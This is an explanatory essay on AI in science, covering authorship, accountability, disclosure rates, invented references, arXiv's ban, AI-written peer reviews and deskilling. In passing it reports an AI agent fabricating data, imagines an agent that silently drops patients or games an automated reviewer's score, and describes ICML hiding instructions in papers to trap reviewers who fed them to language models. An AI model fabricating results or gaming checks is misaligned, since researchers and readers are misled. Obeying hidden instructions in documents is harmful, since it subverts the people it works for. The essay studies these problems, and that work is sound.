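One could give AI credit for its contribution and leave responsibility with people. *Opinion paper* summarises a survey of the public by Formosa and colleagues, who favour a graded approach in which some AI contributions may earn authorship credit. Respondents thought that help of any kind reduces a writer's credibility, but that human helpers deserve more credit than AI.

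In *Creating A Responsible Authorship Culture in Science*, Wolf, Kiermer and colleagues (2026) would require everyone who claims the credit of authorship to assume accountability too, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) summary. This rules out AI authors, as well as senior professors who add their names to every paper from their department and blame a student when one is wrong.

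The case for crediting AI is strongest as a matter of accuracy. If a model had the main idea and the byline lists three people, readers who see only the byline will credit the wrong party. But an agent can't use credit, because it doesn't apply for jobs or grants. The beneficiary would be the company that sells it. A statement of who did what can correct the record without making anyone an author. The social scientist Robert Braun proposed a version of this in *Nature* in September 2026. His CRediT-AI framework, as IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* explains, would have authors specify where AI shaped each human contribution while people keep the responsibility. (Whether authors make such statements honestly is a problem for disclosure rules.)

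### When an error comes to light

If a critic writes to the journal about the blood tests, the editors contact the corresponding author and should copy in every other author. ICMJE expects the corresponding author to respond to critiques and to supply data after publication. If the critic is right, the authors correct or retract the paper. The A-Lab's paper was corrected, and three of OpenAI's October mathematics papers were retracted.

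Branas and Levine list other grounds on which editors might correct or retract a paper, including invented citations, unverified claims, undisclosed use of generative AI, and AI-made images presented as real observations. An editor can act on any of these without deciding whether the author meant to deceive.

A finding of research misconduct is much more serious. US federal rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error. The drug study's mistake about blood tests is bad epidemiology, so it probably wouldn't count as misconduct, however carelessly the lead researcher had checked. That could change if the agent had invented kidney results for patients whose tests were missing. The AI Scientist did make up data in Luo and colleagues' experiment. If a person did that deliberately and hid it, it would be fabrication.

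The lead researcher didn't invent the results and didn't know about them. But Resnik and colleagues point out that US rules also allow a misconduct finding against someone who acted recklessly, and they consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing its output. If she submitted the manuscript unread, she could be guilty. If she read the code and the logs and still missed the invented results, she probably made an honest mistake. Most real cases would fall between these, such as one where she read the manuscript closely but never opened the logs. Resnik and colleagues say that charging a scientist over an agent's act would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

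Some scientists will find this harsh. Institutions don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible when a student fabricates data, but they can punish the student. When an agent fabricates data, there is nobody else in the laboratory to hold responsible, and Resnik and colleagues think that letting everyone off would create the responsibility gap that philosophers have warned about. They are right that somebody must answer for the paper, but that doesn't mean the author deserves all the blame, particularly if the company that sold the agent knew it sometimes filled in missing data. Authorship rules don't apply to that company, and Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell agents to try to avoid liability.

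Correcting one paper may also leave the same error in many others. An agent that mishandles blood tests could spoil the work of every team that uses it, whereas a student with the same habit would spoil only a few studies. Resnik and colleagues suggest linking each agent to the papers it helped produce through a tracking identifier, much like the serial number on an electron microscope. After the drug study's retraction, other teams could then look up which of their papers used the same agent. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same agent, because companies keep updating their systems, and the version that made the mistake may have been replaced by the time anyone notices.

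## Do disclosure rules, penalties and peer review keep authors accountable?

To find the papers that relied on a faulty AI agent, an editor first has to know which papers used an agent, and mostly has to take the authors' word for it. Journals ask authors to say what AI did and threaten penalties if they don't. They count on peer reviewers to catch mistakes the authors missed.

### What authors have to disclose

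In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots or image creators to produce the work. Authors who did must explain how in both the cover letter and the appropriate part of the paper. If they don't, the journal may have to take corrective action and, in some circumstances, may treat the omission as misconduct. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that some authors won't disclose AI use even when asked.

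The non-profit publisher PLOS asks for more. According to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, its April 2026 rules required authors to name the tools, say which parts of the paper the tools affected, and explain how they had checked the output. The disclosure went in its own part of the methods section, or in the acknowledgements if the paper had no methods section. PLOS could retract a paper or notify the authors' institution over undisclosed use, according to a summary by the software company BioRender. PLOS has since updated its policies, and Routledge (2026) explained the changes on December 2 in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

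The most useful part of such a statement explains how authors checked the output. To write that part truthfully, the lead researcher in the drug study would have to check the agent's work or admit that nobody had.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, required much less disclosure in 2025. Authors had to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the research method. They could use one for writing or editing without mentioning it.

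Rules also differ on small uses of AI. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* lets authors correct or shorten their own text with a language model without disclosing it. ICMJE considers grammar correction generally acceptable but still wants authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) now prints an AI statement in every paper. In the editorial explaining this rule, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) disclose that one of them used Google searches, which come with AI overviews. By that standard, almost every scientist who has looked something up this year would have AI use to disclose.

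### Forms that list the tasks

Readers learn very little from a sentence such as "we used ChatGPT", so several groups have designed more detailed statements. In the AID framework, which the librarian Kari Weaver published in 2024, authors give the tool's name and version, then describe what it did under headings that resemble the CRediT roles, such as conceptualization, data analysis and writing. They leave out any heading where they didn't use AI. With GAIDeT, which Yana Suchikova and colleagues proposed in 2025, authors pick the tasks they delegated from a standard list, name the tool, and confirm that they remain responsible for the result.

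Medicine has its own checklist, GAMER, which 51 experts from 26 countries developed. According to Journal Metrics, GAMER's nine items cover AI use in the research itself, such as having a model classify clinical notes, while journals' disclosure policies cover manuscript preparation.

An AID statement for the drug study would list the agent under almost every heading. Readers would learn that the agent had analysed the data, but they would still need the code and the logs to find out that it had dropped every patient with fewer than two blood tests.

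Resnik and Hosseini would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is intentional and substantial. Use is substantial if AI makes decisions that directly affect the results, or if it generates or analyses content, data or images. This standard is better than most journals' rules because it would require researchers to disclose that AI excluded patients from an analysis, but not that it checked their spelling. It's still unclear in some cases, since a model that rewrites a clumsy paragraph has arguably generated content.

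### How many authors comply

Two research letters in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, measured how often authors disclose using AI. The first, led by JAMA Network editor Roy Perlis, covered more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3 percent of them, according to a MedPage Today article reposted in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The rate rose from 1.7 percent at the start of that period to 6 percent at the end. An earlier version of the letter, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found disclosures in 2.7 percent of 82,829 manuscripts.

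The second letter, from Sara Schroter of BMJ Group and her colleagues, reports a study also presented as *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues). Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 percent of the 25,114 manuscripts that 49 BMJ journals received in 2024.

In both studies, authors mostly disclosed the least controversial uses of AI. In the JAMA journals, about two thirds of the disclosures were about correcting or refining language, and only 5.5 percent were about drafting the manuscript.

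Actual use of AI is almost certainly much higher than disclosed use. In surveys, between 28 and 76 percent of researchers say they have used AI in their research, according to a preprint of the BMJ study *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*. Survey figures and disclosure rates aren't directly comparable, because a researcher who used ChatGPT for one paper out of ten counts as a user in a survey but owes a disclosure on only one manuscript. But most manuscripts have several authors, any of whom may have used AI, which makes it more likely that a given manuscript needs a disclosure.

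Software that detects AI-written text gives a second estimate. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It classified 11.3 percent of the articles from March 2025 as more than a tenth AI-written. Over the whole period it flagged 195 articles, only six of which had a statement disclosing that AI was used in the writing. The detector makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged up to 2.2 percent of articles in some months before chatbots became popular, and it missed nine of the 15 articles with such a disclosure, perhaps because their authors had used AI only lightly.

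The largest study suggests that having a rule makes little difference. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated how much AI-written text was in 5.2 million papers. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, nearly always requiring disclosure. AI-written text increased just as fast in those journals as in the others. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that the researchers could read in full, 76 disclosed using AI for writing. They estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

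Most of these rules were not meant to reduce the use of AI, so its growth doesn't mean they failed. The 76 disclosures are stronger evidence against them. Two thirds came from journals with a policy, and since 70 percent of journals have one, that is about what one would expect if policies had no effect. But 76 papers are a small sample, and He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some of the papers may predate it.

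### The cost of being honest

Some authors may not know which uses of AI they should disclose. In a reply to a reader, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the JAMA researchers suggest that authors have differing views on this. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI "revises" or "edits" a text but not when it checks the grammar, although one tool may do all three at once.

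Matsubara's other explanation is that journals rarely say how they will use the information. An author may fear that a reviewer who sees an AI statement will give them less credit for a well-written manuscript. Consistent with this fear, manuscripts that editors at the JAMA journals rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to have disclosed AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This could be because disclosure counts against a paper or because papers written with AI were worse on average, and the study can't show which.

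Jackson and colleagues promise that JCI authors will face no "penalty" for using AI. That promise can bind the journal's own editors, but not a hiring committee that reads the disclosure statement two years later. An author who doesn't disclose AI use runs almost no risk, because AI detectors are too unreliable to justify a misconduct charge.

This makes disclosure a poor guide to which papers need checking. If editors gave extra scrutiny only to papers with an AI statement, they would mostly be checking authors honest enough to write one, and would give others another reason not to disclose AI use. Requesting code and logs from a random sample of all papers would be fairer.

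Perlis makes a more modest case for the disclosure question. He told MedPage Today that journals have to trust authors about AI as they do about everything else, and that answering the question makes authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for the whole article. That may be true, but the BMJ researchers concluded that mandatory questions may have "only limited value" and that journals need other ways to detect undisclosed use.

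### References to papers that don't exist

It is hard to prove that AI wrote a paragraph, but much easier to show that a reference is invented. Research systems that take their citations from a database have largely stopped producing fake ones, but people who get references from a chatbot have not always checked them.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. A few real references always fail to match, for instance because the title has a typing error or the source is obscure. The failure rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the increase as references that AI invented. They estimate that in August 2025 these made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical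 papers, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They expected the total for 2025 to reach nearly 147,000 invented references.

At PubMed Central's rate, about one in nine papers with forty references would contain an invented reference, if no paper had more than one. Most affected papers have only a few. The share of papers in which at least half the references matched nothing has barely grown, except on SSRN, so the problem isn't confined to a few fraudsters who invent entire bibliographies. The authors were often inexperienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

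Another large study found a much lower rate of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 2,810 biomedical papers contained 4,046 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). That is one in 24,000 of the references the team verified, compared with Zhao and colleagues' figure of one in 370 for PubMed Central. Part of the difference is probably because Topaz and colleagues verified references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the identifiers that databases use for real papers, and an invented reference may well have neither. Their figure also averages over several years, including some when the problem was smaller. Both teams found a steep rise, but their rates are approximate.

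Reviewers and moderators miss most of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also followed bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three of the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

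### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is a preprint server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. 404 Media quotes his explanation that if authors clearly didn't check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

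arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover message from the model. One of Dietterich's examples is a note telling the author that the data in a table is only illustrative and the real numbers still need to be filled in. After the ban, Dietterich said, the authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

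arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement when the year is up. Whether they have to submit peer-reviewed work first depends on what they did, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, which gives a senior author a reason to read what a student has written. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, where it expects the collaboration to find and punish the culprit.

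The research integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina notes in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that authors can also appeal. She supports the ban because science has many rules but few ways to enforce them, and because she expects it to hurt paper mills, which sell fake papers, more than legitimate authors.

Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can enforce it. Staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal, and if they pursue only a few, authors will have little reason to worry. The scale of the problem supports his view. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv took in about 3,350 invented references in August 2025 alone. Even if every offending paper contained five, moderators would have about 670 cases a month. The estimate is also statistical and doesn't identify which references are fake,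 so someone would have to check each paper.

Selective enforcement can still deter people if the penalty is severe enough. A one-year ban is a serious threat to a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job, but a much smaller one to a professor who has already published two hundred. Zhao and colleagues' data end before the ban began, so they can't be used to tell whether it has deterred anyone.

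A more basic weakness is that the ban catches only careless authors. Anyone who checks that the references exist and deletes the model's messages can avoid it, whatever else is wrong with the paper. If all forty references in the drug study exist, arXiv would have no grounds to ban its authors, even though none of them had read the code. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claims they're cited for are more common than invented ones, and much harder to detect. Sigurðsson adds that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

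The penalty is still worth having, because an invented reference shows that the authors failed at one of the easiest checks in research. But readers can't infer from a reference list without invented entries that the authors checked anything else.

### More papers, and a worse way to sort them

arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, over twice as many as in 2020, according to Times Higher Education. Not every server has had such a flood. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reported in October that AI-assisted submissions in biology and medicine were increasing, but that its servers had not yet seen the deluge that others had.

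AI is probably one cause of the growth. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They compared how many papers scientists submitted before and after their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, using similar scientists who didn't appear to use AI as a comparison group. After adopting AI, scientists submitted 36 percent more papers to arXiv, 53 percent more to bioRxiv and 60 percent more to SSRN.

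The increase was largest, up to 89 percent, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This is good news if AI has freed them from the extra work of writing in a foreign language. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who used AI cited newer and less famous papers.

The study can't prove that AI caused the extra output. Scientists who are about to have a productive year may be more likely to start using AI. The method also counts scientists as AI users from their first flagged paper, and people who write many papers have more chances to be flagged.

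Writing style used to give reviewers some help in judging a paper, because a team that had thought hard about its work could often describe it in precise, complex prose. To test whether this still holds, Kusumegi and colleagues scored abstracts with a standard readability formula, which rates long words and long sentences as more complex. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a peer-reviewed venue had published the paper. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal.

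Complex writing isn't necessarily good writing, and models from before mid-2024 wrote differently from today's. But the underlying reason, that polished prose no longer takes effort, is likely to last. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that overloaded editors will fall back on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt the researchers who gained most from AI.

### Reviews that AI wrote

Reviewers are short of time too, and they can use the same tools. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, keep the manuscript confidential, and disclose any use of AI. Of 78 medical journals with guidance on AI in peer review in 2024, 46 banned it and 32 allowed it under conditions such as confidentiality, according to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*.

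The JCI bans the use of AI in peer review completely, for editors as well as reviewers. Jackson and colleagues' first reason is confidentiality, since a company might train its models on an uploaded manuscript. They cite the dispute over whether OpenAI benefited from Buckmaster's prompts. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer would reduce this risk, but the journal can't verify whether a reviewer used one. Their better reason is that they want the expert's opinion. Editors could get an AI review themselves if they wanted one.

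BJPS (2026), a philosophy of science journal, also forbids referees to use AI for their reports. Referees may not even run a manuscript through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The editors explain that philosophy aims at understanding, not merely at generating truths, and admit they would rather be too strict than too permissive.

Hardly any reviewers say they use AI. Among the JAMA journals, *JAMA Network Open* had the highest disclosure rate, at 0.9 percent. These rates are very weak evidence of how many reviewers use AI, because the journals' guidance forbids it and a reviewer who discloses it is admitting to a violation.

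In machine learning, however, the company behind the AI detector Pangram estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. ICLR had allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted.

Another machine-learning conference, ICML, allowed some of its 2026 reviewers to use a language model for limited help, while others had agreed to use none. To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that a person would not notice but that would lead a language model to include certain phrases in its review. They announced in March that they had found 795 reviews containing these phrases by people who had agreed not to use AI, and they rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted to ICML.

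ICML could punish reviewers because they were also authors with something to lose. A journal has no such hold over volunteers. The punishment also fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong, and the trap could catch only people who gave the whole file to a model. But the trap produced much firmer evidence than a detector's estimate, and reviewers at the next conference will know they may be checked.

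### What could help reviewers

Banning AI from peer review doesn't give anyone more time to review, and people who check papers without AI can still miss most of the errors.

Software can help peer reviewers most safely with mechanical checks. The JCI already uses it to look for duplicated or manipulated images, mostly in papers that it may accept. A program could also look up every reference, but a person would have to check what it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and could confirm only 30 as invented. Automatically rejecting flagged papers would therefore punish many honest authors who cite unusual sources. Polar Research has a sensible policy of permanently rejecting papers over invented references unless the authors can show that the references are real.

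Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could also verify claims and even assess how new the work is. An editor can check a reported mismatch between a paper and its code much more easily than a novelty score, and authors would soon learn to write for the score. If a journal relied on a model like The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, an agent could revise a manuscript overnight until it got a passing score, and the revisions might not improve the paper in any way that matters to scientists.

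Limiting how many papers each person may submit would directly reduce the number of submissions. Scientists who could send a journal or conference only a few papers a year would have to decide which ones deserved a reader's time, which would restore some of the selection that the effort of writing used to provide. Unlike sorting by reputation, a cap would treat a newcomer who writes with AI's help the same as a famous professor. It would be hardest on people who contribute to many projects, such as statisticians, and authors could evade it by sending their papers elsewhere or leaving a name off the byline.

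A journal can also require a named person to answer to the editor for each review, even if the authors never learn the reviewer's name. Journals already require this kind of accountability from authors, and a reviewer could sign without reading just as easily as an author could. The rule would work better if reviewers had to say what they had examined. A reviewer of the drug study might write that she had read the manuscript and run the code but had not opened the logs. The editor would then know that nobody had looked at the analyses the agent tried and dropped, and could find someone to check them before publication.

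## Does working with AI weaken researchers' own skills?

A reviewer who runs the drug study's code has to be able to read it. She probably learned how by writing analyses and getting many of them wrong. Scientists worry that she will forget how once agents write the analyses for her, and that her students will never learn. People often confuse these two problems with each other and with a milder one, in which researchers do worse only while they have the tool to rely on.

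### Forgetting, never learning and relying on the tool

Deskilling means that someone loses an ability because a machine now does the task, while failure to acquire skills means that a newcomer never learns the ability because a machine did the task from the start. People who rely on a tool can also keep an ability but not use it. For example, a radiologist with automation bias accepts a wrong suggestion from the software, but might judge the same scan correctly without it.

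Suppose the statistician on the drug team reads the agent's manuscript and misses the problem with the blood tests. If she would have caught it three years ago but now misses it even when she works without AI, she has lost a skill. Her junior colleague may miss it because she has never worked through a set of health records by hand. Or either of them might have spotted it in the raw data if they had not already read an answer in a tidy manuscript.

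Each explanation needs its own evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to test how people perform without AI, both before they start using it and after long use, and compare them with similar people who never used it. To show that AI keeps people from acquiring a skill, they have to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it, then test everyone without it. If the problem is only reliance, performance should recover when people work without the tool.

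### Finding polyps without AI

Much of the evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. Clinics record how often each doctor finds one, which gives researchers a measure of skill that few professions have.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the margin of error for this six-point fall as 1.6 to 10.5 points. The review found no other direct evidence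 of deskilling among clinicians.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between the two periods. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Before the system arrived, all patients had colonoscopies without AI. If doctors later tended to use AI on patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they couldn't adjust for differences that weren't recorded. A comparison group of similar doctors who never got the system would have shown whether detection fell over the same period anyway.

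Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the system on other days. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the researchers' suggestion that constant exposure can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor who is used to software checking the screen may look less carefully on days without it, and may become careful again if the software is removed permanently.

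A Norwegian trial was better suited to test this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

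| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might have faded once they stopped using the system.

That is plausible, but the trial is too small to rule out a real loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. AI also didn't help them find more polyps, so perhaps they paid little attention to it, and a tool they ignored would be unlikely to weaken their skills. The inexperienced doctors kept gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

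Three months is also very little time to forget a skill. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had relied on automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Professionals can therefore lose skills by relying on automation, but nobody has yet used research agents for close to a decade.

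### Learning to program with an assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

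The programmers who had the AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent, according to Scientific American. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17 percent, or 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, but 4.15 points is closer to 15 percent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. This makes the result more relevant to scientists, who often have to learn an unfamiliar method mid-career.

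The assistant didn't save much time either. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But everyone with the assistant completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

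| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
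| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. Using the assistant did not prevent learning as long as people tried to understand what it gave them. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the best score comes from two people.

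The experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) is more useful on this point because it varied the tool. Students did better with an AI tutor that had safeguards to protect their learning than with plain access to a chatbot. The tool's design therefore makes a difference, however curious the user is.

The hour-long programming experiment is weak evidence about how skills develop over years, because participants took the quiz straight away and had no particular reason to remember Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, since a person who delegates a whole task doesn't have to think of a question. A longer study would be hard to run because participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In an early pilot, 35 percent of that group did, and in the next one, about a quarter did despite a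 warning.

Longer studies exist for schoolchildren. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land. Generative AI raised the pupils' homework scores by 18 percent and cut their homework time by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that a gap between coursework and exam scores can't be attributed to AI, because the two also differ in format, stakes and timing. That objection applies less to a fall in the exam scores themselves.

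### What happens to scientists?

None of these experiments tested whether scientists who work with research agents get worse at designing a study, choosing a statistical method or judging a result. Emami and colleagues warn that overreliance may deskill scientists, especially junior ones, but for the effect on skills they cite only Shen and Tamkin's experiment and research on AI users in general. The programming result probably applies best to scientists, since many of them write code and often learn new libraries. Colonoscopy is much less like research. A doctor repeats the same search hundreds of times a year and a laboratory can confirm what she finds, whereas an epidemiologist may never learn that she overlooked a bias.

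The largest study of junior scientists measures how much they use AI to write. For *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, an AI detector, and checked a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that an AI-written abstract usually indicates AI writing in the main text.

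In *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, 李 (2026) reports that a detector found no AI writing before 2023. It flagged 1.7 percent of abstracts in 2023, 18.8 percent in 2025 and 29.4 percent in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

Gross and colleagues argue that students who delegate their writing lose a way of testing their ideas as well as practice at prose. When researchers have to state an idea precisely, they often discover that the logic or the method doesn't work. A student who lets a model write the chapter may never notice a flaw in the argument, because the model will produce fluent text that hides it.

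The study doesn't show whether AI harmed anyone's ability to do research, and the researchers accept this. Among graduates who had also done their first degree in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17 percent less likely to go into academia and 16 percent more likely to go into industry. They may have been less well prepared for research, but as Gross points out, a student who already plans to work for a company also has less reason to labour over a dissertation that few people will read. AI writing was also more common among students from countries where English isn't the main language, and some of them may have done all the thinking themselves and used AI to put it into English.

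They also used Claude to draft parts of their own paper, then revised the text heavily. This is consistent with their concern, which is for students who have not yet learned to write a paper. The three of them already know how, so they can recognise a bad draft and fix it.

Some scientists have described how working with AI affects them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States. One said that each time they let AI explain an argument instead of struggling with it, the struggle was harder the next time, which sounds like deskilling. Another had missed obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them, and found it hard to look for a sixth idea when given five. That problem may go away when they work without the AI's list. A third said they could understand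 papers much faster because they no longer had to wait for a meeting with their adviser to ask a question.

These accounts are anecdotes, and people are poor judges of their own abilities. But the accounts suggest that AI can weaken one researcher's skills and build another's, so a study that reported only the average effect would miss that difference.

### Skills that people can do without

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Satellite navigation, for example, has made drivers worse at finding their own way, and few mind. One mathematician in the survey compared AI to calculators, which never stopped anyone from taking the time to understand a problem.

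Some research skills will probably go the same way. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. A scientist who forgets how to format a chart loses almost nothing and can spend the time on something harder. Several mathematicians said AI had freed them from technical details to think about how the pieces of an argument fit together, although one expected AI to overtake them at that too within a year or two.

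Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to lead mathematicians to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about deep understanding, judgment and the ability to explain. That would be a good outcome, but it assumes that people can develop judgment without having proved many theorems themselves. One survey respondent doubted that anyone could become a real mathematician only by reading proofs. They could follow every line of an AI-generated proof and still not feel that the insight was theirs.

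Working with AI can also build skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the difference may have come from the doctors themselves rather than their training. Still, the idea is plausible, because a beginner gets immediate feedback whenever the software marks a growth she had overlooked.

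### Why checking is different

People can safely forget a skill if the machine that does the task hardly ever fails or if its failures are obvious. Calculators make mistakes so rarely that nobody needs to redo the sum. A driver who can't read a map usually notices when the navigation system fails, because she ends up in the wrong place. Research agents don't yet meet either condition. The manuscript about the heartburn drug would look equally convincing whether the 30 percent came from the drug or from the blood tests.

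Catching such a failure takes some of the same knowledge that the agent is replacing. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, read it and understand the concepts behind it, because a person who supervises an AI programmer needs all three skills. The gap between the groups was widest on finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. They ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison between skills, and it rests on a few questions, so the exact pattern may not hold up.

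A person can check work without having all the skills of the person or machine that did it. The researcher who supervised Claude's attack on HAWK didn't need to be an expert in that kind of cryptography, and mathematicians can accept the Riemann proof without reading it, because a computer can confirm both results. Checkers need to know more when a computer can confirm less, and in epidemiology it can confirm very little of what matters.

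If AI becomes as reliable at checking research as calculators are at arithmetic, people will no longer need that skill to catch errors. Until then, letting it decline would be reckless, particularly since Brodeur and colleagues found that researchers miss most errors in published papers even when they work without AI.

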